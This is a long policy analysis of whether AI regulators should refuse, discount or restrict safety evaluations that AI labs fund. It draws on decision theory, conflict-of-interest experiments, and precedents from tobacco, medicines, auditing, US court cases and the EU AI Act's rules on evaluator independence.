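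Calibration studies are useful only if the biases in them come from the same distribution as the biases in real evaluations. An evaluator that knows it is being tested will probably take more care than usual, and it has no client who wants the model to pass. Evaluators would have to believe that the models came from a paying lab. This would be awkward to arrange, though perhaps not impossible, and until someone does it, regulators can only guess how much to discount the evidence.

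Some regulators may prefer to plan for the worst case rather than guess how reliable the evaluator is. If the evaluator might pass unsafe models as readily as safe ones, its pass could leave the risk at the original 20%, so a cautious regulator would give it no credit. Bradley and Steele show that a person following one rule for cautious decisions would even pay to avoid free evidence, because the evidence can replace a clear probability with a vague one. They see this as a drawback of the rule and favour another that permits people to avoid such evidence but never requires it.

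### Can officials discount correctly?

Good's proof assumes that readers will use the evidence properly and are certain that they will. Neth points out that sensible people have reason not to be certain of this. If you think the stranger at the racetrack has a fair chance of talking you into a bad bet, it can be rational to walk away before hearing the tip.

The argument is stronger for a funding ban, because the person who decides on a ban usually isn't the person who reads the evidence. A legislature writes the rule for a regulator, or a regulator's leadership writes it for future staff. Neth notes that Good's argument doesn't work when you decide whether someone else should learn more before choosing, a point Good made in 1974. A legislature that expects officials to be too trusting can therefore rationally refuse evidence on their behalf.

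Officials may trust conflicted evaluators too much, but most of the evidence on this comes from volunteers in laboratories. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that people generally don't discount biased advice enough, even when they know about the conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, ran a similar experiment in which advisers knew how many dots in a large grid were filled in, and advised partners who could see only a small part of it. The advisers earned more if their partner guessed too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated by 92 dots on average, compared with 29 when they didn't have to. Their partners trusted them less after disclosure, but still guessed 100 dots too high, compared with 14 without it.

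People make similar mistakes when evidence is withheld. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested Milgrom's idea with a simple game. A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it or keep quiet. The sender earned more if the receiver guessed high. Receivers should have treated silence as a sign of the lowest number, but they guessed too high, and senders profited by hiding middling numbers. Receivers improved when they got immediate feedback after every round. An AI regulator gets very little feedback of this kind, since it may discover that a pass was a mistake only after something has gone badly wrong.

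Other experiments are more encouraging. In *The Value of and Demand for Diverse News Sources* (Calford and Chakraborty, 2022), 63% of subjects corrected properly for biased signals, and the rest were split between correcting too little and too much. However, the bias was transparent. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) argues that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Evaluators who give up a little early are not lying, and their reports will look much like anyone else's.

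People can also discount advice too much when they learn of a conflict of interest. *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) reports six experiments on advisers who gave good advice but had to disclose a conflict. Disclosure damaged their relationship with the people they advised more than intended. The experiments may exaggerate the problem for regulators, whose staff have more training than these volunteers and can follow a written method. But they suggest that telling staff to give evidence less weight is a poor instruction unless it specifies how much less.

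A ban meant to stop company-funded evaluations from swaying officials probably has to prevent officials from reading them. Telling officials to ignore an evaluation they have already read may achieve little. *Intentionally “Biased”*, by Dietvorst and Simonsohn, reports that people purposely use information they have been told to ignore, although they can be persuaded not to.

### Selective reporting and the cost of checking

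Selective reporting is a common argument for refusing evidence, but a funding ban deals with only part of it. Suppose a lab can quietly commission evaluations from five strict, independent evaluators, none with a conflict of interest, and submit only the best result. Each evaluator passes an unsafe model 10% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, an unsafe model has a 41% chance of getting at least one pass, and a model submitted with a pass still has about a 9% risk of being unsafe, well above the limit.

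The remedy is to make labs and evaluators register each evaluation before it begins, so that the regulator knows how many results to expect. This restores the condition that Milgrom's sceptical buyer needed. Oostrom's work on medicine gives registration some support, since it found a smaller sponsorship effect after journals began to require it. A funding ban helps with selection mainly when a lab uses its money to choose which evaluators keep operating or which projects they finish.

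The work of vetting is a better argument for refusal. Good's theorem applies only to evidence that takes no money or effort to use, and evidence from an evaluator with a conflict of interest takes a lot of effort to use well. To discount an evaluation properly, officials might have to read the contract, inspect the logs, find out which tests the evaluator dropped and repeat some of the work. A ban replaces those tasks with a check on the evaluator's finances. If the result is unlikely to change the decision, avoiding even a modest amount of work justifies refusal.

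But whether the saving is worthwhile depends on how much other evidence the regulator has. With ten independent evaluations of the same model, it loses little by ignoring an eleventh. If the only thorough test came from an evaluator with a conflict of interest, the effort of checking it could matter less than the risk of deciding without it. Investigating an evaluator's finances also takes work, particularly if the ban covers donors and past employment.

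### Incentives and public trust

Good's theorem treats the evidence as fixed, but a regulator's rule also affects who produces future evidence. If evaluators know that the regulator will refuse their work if they have a tie to a lab, some will avoid the tie. The rule only has this effect if the regulator commits to it beforehand. Once a good report exists, the regulator has every reason to read it, whoever paid for it, and evaluators who expect the regulator to make an exception have less reason to turn down the money.

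Sah and Loewenstein's later experiments support the general idea, though they tested disclosure rather than refusal. Advisers could choose whether to accept a payment scheme that created a conflict of interest. When they didn't have to disclose the conflict, 63% accepted, compared with 33% when they did. In another experiment with university alumni, the figures were 39% and 16%. Required disclosure also made advice less biased on average, because fewer advisers had a conflict.

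These results support a ban less than they seem to, because they show that a milder rule can also change behaviour. A ban therefore has to add enough independence to make up for the evidence it excludes, and nobody appears to have compared the two rules directly. The advisers could also avoid the conflict by choosing a different payment scheme. In the experiment where they had no choice, disclosure made their advice worse. An evaluator with no other source of money is in a similar position, and a ban would more likely put it out of business than make it independent.

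Discounting can create an incentive too, if officials do it well. In the numerical example, a lab that wants approval needs an independent pass whether the regulator refuses conflicted passes or gives them the correct weight. The advantage of a ban is that evaluators don't have to guess how sceptical a particular official will be.

The last argument is that the public won't trust a decision that rests on industry-funded evidence, even if officials weighed it perfectly. *The Principle of Total Evidence* (Schurz, 2024) discusses the apparent conflict between using all available evidence and political reasons for leaving some out. The trust argument has a little experimental support. When Sah and Loewenstein's advisers had to disclose conflicts of interest, their partners rated their trust in advisers who had rejected the conflict at 3.7 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for those who had accepted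 it.

Public trust in a regulator is only worth having if the regulator deserves it. A ban could reassure the public even if the remaining evaluators had worse access to the models and missed more dangers. It could also damage trust if an excluded report's warning proved correct.

### Accepting warnings but not reassurance

In the example, a fail from the conflicted evaluator implies a risk of 83%, slightly more than the 82% implied by a fail from the independent evaluator. The conflicted evaluator is worse at catching unsafe models, but this is outweighed by how rarely it fails safe ones, 2% of the time compared with 5%. An evaluator that would rather pass models probably has a good reason when it fails one.

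This suggests an asymmetric rule, under which the regulator gives full weight to a failing result from an evaluator with a conflict of interest but doesn't count a passing result toward approval.

In the example, a complete ban would lose useful evidence from the conflicted evaluator's failing reports. With only the independent evaluator's reports, the regulator approves 760 safe models and 20 unsafe ones out of 1,000. Suppose it also withholds approval whenever the conflicted evaluator fails a model, and that the two evaluators make their mistakes independently. It then blocks eight of the 20 unsafe models but also holds back about 15 safe ones. A 5% limit implies that approving one unsafe model does as much harm as approving 19 safe ones does good, so the benefit of blocking the eight far outweighs the loss of the 15. A pass from the conflicted evaluator wouldn't change any decision here,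 because a model that the independent evaluator failed would still have a 73% risk of being unsafe.

*The (Mis)use of Information in Decentralised Markets* (2025) finds a similar asymmetry in markets where a seller can approach several buyers. Extra information improves the outcome when it might turn a buyer's acceptance into a rejection, but can make it worse when it might turn a rejection into an acceptance. A lab that can try several evaluators in search of a pass is in much the same position as the seller.

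The rule assumes that the evaluator's funder wants a pass. If a rival lab pays, the evaluator may instead be biased toward failing the model. Suppose a rival-funded evaluator fails 95% of unsafe models but also 30% of safe ones. The chance that a model is unsafe would be only 44% after a fail and 1.8% after a pass, which is lower than after an independent evaluator's pass. The regulator should then accept the pass and be wary of the fail. A better version of the rule would refuse whichever result the funder wanted, but officials would have to know which result that was. This is hard when an evaluator takes money from several competing labs.

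Some funders without a competing product may also gain from alarm. A foundation that exists to reduce AI risk may find it easier to raise money after a frightening result, and so may the evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues observe that disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts, but that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain. Regulators applying a rule that covers only lab money would treat these evaluators as independent and take their warnings at face value.

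Under the asymmetric rule, the regulator may also receive few warnings. A lab has little reason to pay for an evaluation that can count only against it, and it can deny an inconvenient evaluator access to its next model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. The rule would need a protected way for evaluators to send warnings to the regulator. Without one, the regulator would seldom receive the reports that the 83% figure describes.

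A regulator that counts only the fails from conflicted evaluators can also overestimate the risk. If ten such evaluators each have a 2% chance of failing a safe model, the chance that at least one does is 18%. The regulator would put the chance that the model is unsafe at 83% if it read only the one fail. If it also counted the nine passes, and the evaluators' mistakes were unrelated, that chance would be about 6%. But if all ten evaluators share the same leniency, the nine passes are much weaker evidence of safety, and the warning may well be right. The regulator can't settle this by rereading the reports, so it would have to use the warning as a reason to order an independent test.

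## How have other regulators and courts treated industry-funded evidence?

Regulators in other fields have dealt with industry-funded evidence for decades. They rarely refuse a study just because industry paid for it, but they are much stricter about who assesses it. Tobacco control comes closest to a funding ban, while medicines regulators base most of their decisions on company-funded research.

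### Tobacco

Most countries belong to the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a World Health Organization (WHO) treaty. Article 5.3 requires them to protect their tobacco policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". In 2008 the member countries adopted WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3*, which cover every branch of government that can affect public health policy. Under the guidelines, governments should limit their dealings with the industry, refuse partnerships with it, take none of its money and keep its employees off any committee that sets tobacco policy.

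These rules mostly cover governments' relationships with the tobacco industry. They don't tell governments to ignore the industry's data, and they recommend requiring tobacco companies to report on their products, marketing and lobbying.

WHO (2017) extended this approach to an intermediary between the industry and researchers. Philip Morris International had announced it would give about $80 million a year for 12 years to a new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. WHO refused to work with the foundation and advised governments to do the same, largely because of the industry's record. Tobacco companies had promoted "light" and "mild" cigarettes as an alternative to quitting while knowing they were no less harmful, and Philip Morris had spent about $24 million on a case against Uruguay over its health warnings. WHO concluded that research funded by tobacco companies and their front groups "cannot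 be accepted at face value".

That phrase is a recommendation to discount the research rather than refuse it. WHO also said that tobacco companies should not fund the research still needed on less harmful products, but that statement does not cover what a government should do with finished studies. WHO has been firmer about partnerships. When the foundation renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking, WHO's *Alert on Philip Morris-funded Foundation name change* (2024) repeated that WHO would not partner with it.

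Some medical journals go further and refuse tobacco-funded papers. *PLOS Medicine* stopped considering them in 2010, and *The BMJ* followed in 2013. A journal loses little by refusing them, because the authors can publish elsewhere and no decision about a product depends on the journal.

A regulator that must approve or reject a product has less freedom, even when the product is tobacco. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires companies to submit evidence on the health risks of new tobacco products. In 2019 it allowed Philip Morris to sell IQOS, a device that heats tobacco without burning it, after reviewing an application that included the company's own studies. (The United States signed the tobacco treaty but never ratified it.)

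### Medicines and pesticides

Drug companies normally pay for the trials of their new drugs, and pesticide companies pay for the safety tests of their products. A large drug trial can cost tens of millions of dollars, and governments see little reason to pay for it when the company will keep the profits. The law also puts the burden of proof on the company, which can't sell its product until the evidence is good enough. A medicines regulator that refused company-funded trials would have almost no evidence to review and would approve very few drugs.

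Drug regulators control how companies produce evidence. Before a trial starts, the company writes down its methods and main outcome, shows the plan to the regulator and registers the trial publicly. Afterwards, it has to submit failed trials as well as successful ones. The FDA also gets individual patient data so its statisticians can redo the analysis. Its inspectors visit trial sites to compare the original records with what the company sent. The European Medicines Agency has traditionally relied more on companies' own analyses, and began a pilot project with raw data only in 2022.

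*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) showed how much difference this access can make by comparing the FDA's files on 74 company-sponsored trials with the published versions. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals had published 37 of those. Of the 36 that the FDA considered negative or questionable, 22 were unpublished and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, compared with 51% by the FDA's assessment. The FDA had a much more accurate picture even though companies had paid for all the evidence it read. This fits Oostrom's finding that most of the sponsorship effect came from selective publication.

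In the 1970s, FDA inspectors discovered that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, which tested drugs and pesticides for many companies, had falsified data. The FDA and later the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) responded with rules of good laboratory practice, which require a laboratory to write its study plan in advance, keep the raw data and have a quality-assurance team that is separate from the people running the study. The EPA won't rely on data from a laboratory that turns away its inspectors, and it may reject a study if the laboratory broke the rules. These grounds for refusing evidence concern the laboratory's conduct and apply regardless of who its client was.

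Since 2021, the EU has required companies and the laboratories they hire to notify the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) of studies commissioned for an application, including applications for pesticides. If a study is not notified and the company has no good reason, the whole application can be invalid. This makes it harder for a company to commission several studies and submit only the most favorable one.

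Good laboratory practice mainly ensures that a report matches what the laboratory did. A well-documented study can still use too few animals or address the wrong question. Similar rules might catch an AI evaluator that invented its scores, but they would not catch one that stopped testing a model too early and recorded this accurately.

Tobacco and medicines regulators treat industry money differently mainly because they need different things from industry. A government can raise cigarette taxes or ban advertising without help from tobacco companies, because independent research has established that smoking kills. A medicines regulator has to assess a new drug that often only its maker has studied. The studies it checks are also of a fairly standard kind, which makes them much easier to inspect than the tobacco-funded reviews of passive smoking.

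The industries' aims and records also matter. WHO quoted the UN General Assembly's view that there is a "fundamental conflict of interest" between the tobacco industry and public health. Drug companies also have reasons to hide harms, and some have done so, but both they and regulators want effective drugs to reach patients. In 2006 a US federal judge found that the major cigarette companies had spent decades defrauding the public about the dangers of smoking. Nobody has established anything comparable about frontier labs, so the tobacco precedent would be a poor basis for refusing their money.

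Regulators can't do without the labs' own tests of frontier AI, just as medicines regulators can't do without companies' trials. But frontier AI lacks most of the safeguards that make this dependence tolerable in medicine. It has no general register of evaluations and no settled standard for how hard a tester must try, and outsiders often can't repeat a test on the same version of a model. This is a reason to build those safeguards, and perhaps to refuse evidence from conflicted evaluators until the safeguards exist. Medical history doesn't show whether such a temporary ban would work, because medicines regulators kept accepting company-funded trials in the decades before trial registration.

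### Who may judge the evidence

Companies can pay for drug trials in Europe, but they can't employ the experts who assess those trials. The European Medicines Agency (2024) set out its current rules for these experts in a policy that took effect in May 2025. The rules for an ordinary committee member are as follows.

| Interest in a drug company | While it lasts | For three years afterwards |
|---|---|---|
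| Job | Barred from all the agency's work | Barred from work on that company's products |
| Consultancy on general matters | Barred from all the agency's work | Barred from work on that company's products |
| Consultancy on one product | Barred from all the agency's work | Barred from work on that product |
| Shares or personal fees | Barred from all the agency's work | No restriction |
| Running a company's trial | Barred from work on that product and others for the same condition | Barred from work on that product |
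| Company grant to the expert's institution | No restriction | No restriction |
| Close relative's job, consultancy or shares | Barred from work on that company's products | No restriction |

The agency's three-year limit applies only to the chairs of its main committees, who must have had no industry job in that time. Someone who left a drug company last year can still join a committee, as long as they stay away from that company's products. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), which argues for stricter EU rules on AI evaluators, overstates the limit by describing the agency as restricting experts from having had industry jobs within three years.

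The agency's rules on grants are more lenient than a funding ban. A company can fund an expert's institution, even for the expert's own research, without restricting what the expert does as an ordinary committee member. A chair whose institution receives such funding must step aside when the committee discusses that company's products, and a member in the same position can't lead assessments of them. The agency says it has to balance impartiality against access to the best expertise, and notes that experts' interests and experience are often what make them useful.

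The policy is stricter about contractors. It treats contract research organisations, which run trials for drug companies, as drug companies. Their employees therefore can't assess medicines for the agency, although the agency can accept the organisations' trials as evidence. AI evaluators that work for labs have a lot in common with these contractors. An AI regulator that copied the European approach would read the evaluators' reports but would not let the evaluators' staff interpret them on its behalf.

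When the only people who understand a subject have a conflict of interest, the agency can invite them as expert witnesses. They may testify but can't join the committee's discussion or help it reach a conclusion. The FDA also screens its outside advisers, but it can grant waivers to those it needs.

Judgments of the EU's Court of Justice required the European Medicines Agency to tighten its policy on competing interests, according to the agency's *Revised rules on handling of competing interests published*. The agency says it made the changes to remove any possible doubt about the objective impartiality of its assessments. Under the revised policy, it looks closely at universities and hospitals. If one unit of a hospital manufactures medicines, people who work in that unit can't take part in the agency's work, but the agency doesn't treat the rest of the hospital as a drug company.

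EFSA looks back further. According to Uuk, its experts must declare their interests from the previous five years, including investments, jobs, consultancy, research funding and seats on advisory bodies. Experts must declare an interest from four years ago, but it doesn't automatically exclude them. Both agencies publish the declarations, so journalists and rival companies can look for omissions.

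The US rule on auditor independence, 17 CFR 210.2-01, is a closer model for a ban on evaluators because it applies to firms as well as to individuals. Public companies must file audited accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the SEC doesn't recognise an audit by an accountant who isn't independent. The general test is whether a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would think the accountant capable of impartial judgement. The rule also lists relationships that fail this test.

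An audit firm can't own any shares in its client, and neither can the people who work on the audit or their immediate families. Most loans and joint business ventures with the client are also prohibited. The firm can't keep the client's books, value its assets, design its financial systems or act as its lawyer, since it might then have to check its own work or argue the client's case. Its fee can't depend on what it finds.

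The same rule restricts people who move between the client and the audit firm. Someone who joins the firm from the client can't help audit the accounts from their time at the client. If a member of the audit team takes a senior financial job at the client, the firm no longer counts as independent unless that person has first spent roughly a year away from the audit. The rule also requires the lead partner to hand over the audit after five years and stay away from it for another five.

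But the rule still allows the largest financial tie, the client's payment for the audit. In 2002, Congress tried to reduce the resulting pressure on auditors by having a committee of the client's independent directors hire and pay them. An AI rule modelled on this one would let a lab pay for an evaluation but bar the evaluator from owning the lab's shares or selling it other services. It is doubtful that this would be strict enough, because the auditors in Moore and colleagues' experiment still favoured their client slightly, and AI evaluators lack the detailed standards and exposure to lawsuits that help keep auditors careful.

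### Can a court ignore a study because of who paid?

In *Exxon Shipping v. Baker* (2008), the US Supreme Court explicitly declined to rely on research because Exxon had partly funded it. Exxon wanted to reduce the punitive damages it owed for the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska. It had helped fund research on how juries decide such awards while it was appealing an earlier verdict of $5 billion. The researchers, including the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, gave the same hypothetical case to many mock juries to see how predictable their awards were.

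In footnote 17 of the Court's opinion, Justice David Souter listed four publications from this research, noted that Exxon had paid for part of the work, and wrote "we decline to rely on it" (quoted in Kellermann, *Exxon-tainted research?*). Souter did not say that the studies were wrong or that Exxon had influenced them.

The refusal did not hurt Exxon's case, since Souter still described punitive awards as starkly unpredictable and the Court overturned the $2.5 billion award. According to the ABA Journal's *Footnote 17 in Exxon Decision Gets Dissed and Dissected*, critics complained that he had followed the studies' approach while disclaiming them. If the critics are right, the footnote illustrates how hard it is to ignore evidence after reading it. The footnote doesn't show what the Court would have done if the Exxon-funded studies had been the only evidence on an important point.

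The footnote is also a weak precedent for a regulator. Souter was explaining what the Court had relied on, and he didn't set a rule about what other courts or agencies may consider, or say how much funding is too much. Epstein and Clarke, in *Academic Integrity and Legal Scholarship in the Wake of Exxon Shipping*, argue that courts should judge research by the scientific standards of reliability, validity and transparency, not solely by who funded it. That would be fairer to good researchers, but judges or their advisers would have to check each study, which a ban avoids. Kellermann suggested that companies might fund less social science if lower courts copied the footnote, but wasn't sure whether this would be good or bad.

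US courts more often treat an interested source as a reason for extra scrutiny. In 1995 a federal appeals court had to decide whether experts could testify that Bendectin, a morning sickness drug, caused birth defects. It considered whether they had done their research independently or for the lawsuit. Experts who had done their research only for the lawsuit could still testify, but they needed other objective evidence that their methods were sound, such as peer review.

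### The EPA's ban on its own grant holders

The United States has tried something close to a funding ban, although the money came from the regulator. In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, then head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), barred scientists who held EPA research grants from its advisory committees. The directive covered only current grants and exempted state, tribal and local governments. Pruitt said a grant could compromise a member's independence from the agency, or appear to.

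Peter Adams, a chemical engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, was reviewing the evidence on particulate pollution for the EPA when the agency told him, under a directive on reviewers' funding, to give up either his grant or his role as a reviewer. He kept the grant and had to leave the review. The directive did not restrict industry funding, so a scientist with money from a chemical company would not have faced this choice.

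University scientists fell from 79% of the EPA's Science Advisory Board in 2017 to 47% in 2019, while industry scientists rose from 6% to 22%, according to the Emmett Environmental Law & Policy Clinic's *Courts Strike Down EPA Advisory Committee Directive* (2020). The clinic filed briefs against the directive, and its figures come from the Union of Concerned Scientists, which challenged the directive in court. The directive's bar on grants may explain only part of the change, because the directive also called for regular rotation of members and more state officials.

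Three courts ruled against the EPA in early 2020. In *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Cote (2020) found the directive "arbitrary and capricious", the standard under which US courts strike down agency decisions that lack adequate reasons. The EPA had not explained why its existing rules, which made committee members disclose their finances and step aside when their own research came up, were no longer enough, and it could not cite any grant holder who had given biased advice.

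The EPA had also ignored the effects of the ban. Cote found no evidence that it had worked out how many committee members held grants, or whether removing them would unbalance the committees. It also had not considered scientists who had planned their research expecting to keep both a grant and a seat.

The D.C. Circuit (2020), an appeals court that hears many challenges to federal agencies, came to a similar conclusion in April. For years the EPA had said in its handbook that winning a competitive grant generally raised no question about a scientist's ability to give independent advice on other projects. The EPA reversed this position in the directive without mentioning it. The court also objected that the EPA, which was required to use the best available science, had not considered whether it was excluding some of the best scientists, whom it had itself judged good enough to fund.

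The third ruling, by the First Circuit, was narrower. According to the Emmett Environmental Law & Policy Clinic, it held only that courts could review the directive, and sent the case back to a lower court.

The EPA had also not sought the agreement of the Office of Government Ethics, which federal agencies need to add to the government's common ethics rules. Judge Cote thought no one could sue over this, but the D.C. Circuit held that people could and that the EPA had broken the procedural rule.

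Neither court said agencies can't exclude people because of their funding. The D.C. Circuit rejected the argument that the EPA could never be stricter than the common ethics rules, and said the agency could still exclude people it had previously allowed to serve, provided it explained why. The EPA (2020) made the same point when it announced it would not appeal. It accepted that any future blanket ban on grant holders should go through the ethics office, and returned to its earlier policies in the meantime.

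### What a ban would have to explain

The EPA cases were about who could advise a regulator. Refusing to consider a submission raises a further problem, because agencies often have a legal duty to read it.

When a US agency makes a rule, it must normally let the public submit data and arguments, and must respond to the significant ones. When the Federal Communications Commission decided to leave its limits on radiofrequency radiation unchanged, challengers said it had failed to respond to significant comments. The D.C. Circuit (2021) sent part of the decision back because the agency had not given a reasoned explanation for concluding that its limits protected people from harms other than cancer. An AI regulator that ignored a detailed warning because its author had received compute credits could lose in the same way.

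An agency can disagree with a comment, and it can give a study little weight because of who paid for it, but it has to say so and give a reason that applies to that study. A ban uses one general reason instead, which a court would probably examine more closely if the excluded evidence was important.

A regulator also needs legal authority to restrict the evidence it uses. In January 2021 the EPA adopted a rule that gave more weight to certain studies if their underlying data were publicly available. Although the rule only discounted other studies, which is much milder than banning them, a federal court struck it down within weeks. The EPA had relied on its power to manage its internal affairs, which did not cover a rule about how to weigh science. An AI regulator would be safer with a law that expressly allows it to set independence standards for evaluators.

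The safest design would probably restrict what counts towards a legal requirement but let officials read everything. Under the SEC's auditor rule, for example, a company whose auditor isn't independent hasn't met its duty to file audited accounts, but SEC staff can still read the audit and act on any problem it reveals. An AI law could similarly require an independent evaluation before release and not count work by evaluators with certain ties. The regulator could still read the excluded reports and respond to any warnings in them. The drawback is that biased reports would still reach officials.

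Regulators need to be more careful about excluding evidence when they impose penalties. If a regulator wants to fine a lab or withdraw its model, the lab will usually have a right to defend itself, and its best witness may be an evaluator it paid. If a ban kept that witness from testifying, the lab could challenge it on grounds of basic fairness. The regulator could instead hear the witness and, if it finds the evidence unconvincing, explain why.

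EU law leads to similar results on different grounds. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people a right to have EU institutions handle their affairs impartially, hear them before taking a measure against them and give reasons for decisions. In *Technische Universität München* (1991), a case about import duty on an electron microscope, the Court of Justice held that an institution with room for judgement must examine all the relevant aspects of a case carefully and impartially. The Court found that the European Commission had breached this requirement by relying on experts who lacked the technical knowledge to assess the microscope. So a funding ban that left an EU regulator with independent but unqualified evaluators could itself be unlawful.

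The judgments on the medicines agency suggest that the duty to be impartial supports a ban on conflicted experts whom the regulator appoints. The duty gives less support to a ban on industry-funded submissions, because reading a biased report doesn't make the regulator biased in law. EU measures must also be proportionate, so they can't go further than their purpose requires. A regulator would have to explain why recusal, disclosure or a second evaluation would not be enough.

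A legislature would have more freedom than an agency to impose the ban, at least in the United States. The rule against arbitrary decisions applies to agencies, not to Congress, and the Supreme Court held in 1984 that the Constitution gives the public no general right to make policymakers listen. Writing the ban into a statute would help less in the EU, where legislation must be proportionate and give reasons.

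An agency that writes its own ban should expect objections like those that defeated the EPA. It would need some evidence that lab money can affect evaluations. The medical research and the experiments with auditors would help, and are far more than the EPA offered. But the agency would have to admit that nobody has tested the effect on frontier models. It would also have to estimate how many qualified evaluators the ban would exclude and say who would replace them.

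A regulator also has to justify which financial ties it bans. The EPA never explained why a government grant was disqualifying and a company's money was not, and an AI regulator that banned lab fees but allowed shares in the same lab would face the same complaint. Evaluators with existing contracts would have a claim to some notice, since they took the money when the rules allowed it. A transition period would address most of that objection, but conflicted evaluations would count for longer.

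## What independence do AI rules and bills now require?

No AI law in force appears to require a regulator to refuse an evaluation because a lab paid for it. The existing rules mostly cover whom a regulator may appoint to evaluate a model and, in less detail, whom a lab may hire. Some rules bar evaluators with particular ties to a lab, while others only require officials to consider those ties. The EU has the most detailed rules, and the United States has three state laws and several bills.

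### The EU's scientific panel

Article 68 of the EU's AI Act creates a scientific panel whose members must be independent of every AI provider, not just of the labs whose models they discuss. A provider is a company or other body that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market, so the rule covers many ordinary software firms as well as frontier labs. The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and can send it a formal alert about a dangerous model.

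The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires that, during a two-year term, a member be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship" with a provider, "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". The last few words leave some room for judgement. They probably have to, because anyone who pays for a chatbot subscription has a contract with a provider. The most natural reading is that a lab's employees can't serve at all, and that the Commission decides which other contracts matter. A consulting contract with OpenAI almost certainly would, but a professor's free research account might not.

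The bar doesn't explicitly cover grants or shares. If a lab funds a member's university department, its contract is usually with the university, and members sit on the panel in a personal capacity. Members have a separate duty to declare any interest that "may reasonably be perceived to compromise" their independence, which covers ties like these and the circumstances of close relatives. The European Commission publishes these declarations and considers possible conflicts when it assigns tasks. The AI Office may dismiss a member who breaks the rules. But owning shares in a lab doesn't automatically disqualify a member, whereas owning shares in a drug company does at the European Medicines Agency.

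The panel's rules have no look-back period either. Someone could leave a lab on Friday and join the panel on Monday, as long as they declared any interest that might still look like a conflict.

### Experts who test models for the Commission

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model and appoint independent experts to do the work. It can choose members of the scientific panel, people who answered a public call, or contractors. These experts can get access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and to anything the lab's own employees can see.

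The AI Act requires these experts to be as independent as panel members. However, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, gives the European Commission factors to weigh instead of a list of disqualifying ties. Under Article 3, the Commission "shall take into account" whether an expert shares ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources with a provider. It must also consider the expert's contracts with "the provider concerned or any other provider" over at least the previous 12 months, and any earlier evaluations the expert did for the Commission.

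The Commission still couldn't lawfully appoint an expert it had judged to be dependent on a lab, but Article 3 doesn't specify how strong a tie must be to count as dependence. If an evaluator did a small paid job for Google DeepMind ten months ago and now wants to test one of its models, the regulation allows one official to see the job as minor and finished, and another to see Google DeepMind as a client the evaluator hopes to work for again.

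The phrase "any other provider" also covers money from a lab's competitors. That breadth helps explain why the Commission weighs these ties instead of disqualifying everyone who has them. Most experts in the field have probably had a contract with some company that sells AI, so an absolute bar would leave very few people to appoint.

The list also includes earlier work for the Commission, but the regulation doesn't indicate whether this counts for or against an expert. It may be meant to keep evaluators from depending too much on the Commission for work. That would resemble the EPA's stated concern about advisers who held EPA grants, though the Commission only has to consider the tie.

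If an evaluator uses a lab's compute credits for much of its research, the Commission could reasonably conclude that the two share "resources." It could also decide that the word means only shared offices and equipment, in which case free computing would count only if it came under a contract.

### What the Future of Life Institute wanted

The Commission published a draft of this regulation in March 2026. According to Uuk in the Future of Life Institute's response, the draft's criteria covered shared ownership, governance, management, personnel and resources, and contracts over the preceding 12 months. Uuk objected that the focus on formal contracts left out research funding, access to computing, seats on advisory boards and an institution's general dependence on a lab. The draft also required the Commission only to take the criteria into account, and it didn't require experts to declare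 conflicts of interest, although members of the scientific panel already had to.

Uuk proposed strict rules on current ties and temporarily looser ones on past ties. Until 2 August 2028, people could move directly from a lab into evaluation work without any restriction based on their old job. The field has few qualified people, many of them in industry, so a strict rule on past jobs would exclude much of the expertise. Stricter rules would apply after that date, when Uuk expects the field to have matured.

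| Question | Future of Life Institute's proposal | Final regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Current ties to a lab | Barred for ties to any general-purpose AI company, including research funding and computing access | Weighed |
| Ties that ended in the last 12 months | Ignored until August 2028, then barred for any general-purpose AI company | Contracts weighed |
| Ties that ended 12 to 36 months ago | Ignored until August 2028, then weighed if they were with the company under evaluation | Commission may look back this far, but doesn't have to |
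| Relatives | Current interests of close relatives count | Expert declares relevant circumstances of close relatives |
| Declaration of interests | Public, covering three years | Required, with no set period |
| Jobs at labs after the evaluation | Barred for 12 months | No rule in Article 3 |
| Expert who loses independence | Commission must end the appointment | Commission may end the appointment |

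The main improvement over the draft is that experts must declare their interests. The European Commission used the same definition as for the scientific panel, so an expert would have to declare research funding or free computing if it could reasonably look like a conflict. However, Article 3 refers only to the panel members' duty to declare interests, not to the separate rule that makes their declarations public. The Commission may therefore keep the evaluators' declarations private.

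Under the proposed transition, former lab employees would probably have to sell their shares in the lab before becoming evaluators, because labs often pay staff partly in shares and the proposal would bar all current ties from the start. This seems like a sensible compromise, because shares give an evaluator a direct interest in the result, while the old job also gave them useful knowledge. But an evaluator who is still close to former colleagues might judge their work leniently even without owning shares, and the proposal would accept that risk until 2028.

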